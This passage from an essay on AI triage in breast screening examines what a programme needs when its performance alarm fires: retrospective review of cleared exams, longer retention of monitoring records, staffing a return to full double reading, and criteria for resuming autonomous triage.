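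The alarm doesn't help women whose exams the software has already cleared unless somebody looks at their mammograms again. With a delay of 27 days, as in the Massachusetts data, the site in the example would have cleared about 520 exams before the alarm. Having two radiologists re-read each one would take about 1,040 readings, which is manageable. Vara doesn't mention whether a return to full reading triggers such a review, and a programme that signs up should probably insist on one. If performance had declined slowly, though, nobody would know how far back the review should go.

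A review also depends on records of which exams the software cleared and at what threshold. In the FAMOS study, the platform deleted monitoring data after 30 days, and the team lost one trust's data before analysing it. Since interval cancers can appear two years after an exam, a screening programme has to keep these records for much longer than 30 days.

Returning to full reading would also be hard to staff. Full double reading at this site takes 20,000 readings a year, compared with 6,000 when the software clears 70% of exams and radiologists read the rest twice. The return would more than triple the work in a service that probably adopted the software because it lacked radiologists. In Scotland, the upgrade reached the four machines on dates between September 2016 and May 2019, so only one site or machine at a time would have needed extra readers. If a manufacturer upgraded a whole country's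 machines in a month, many sites might return to full reading at once. The radiologists would also have to read as well as they did before, and the Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that they would.

While a site is back on full reading, the software can keep running in the background, as in the periodic comparisons suggested for Córdoba. Vara doesn't explain what a site must show before it resumes autonomous triage. Full reading would quickly expose a large fault. If the smaller fault in the example persisted, radiologists would find an average of 1.5 wrongly cleared cancers in three months of full reading, and none in 22% of such periods.
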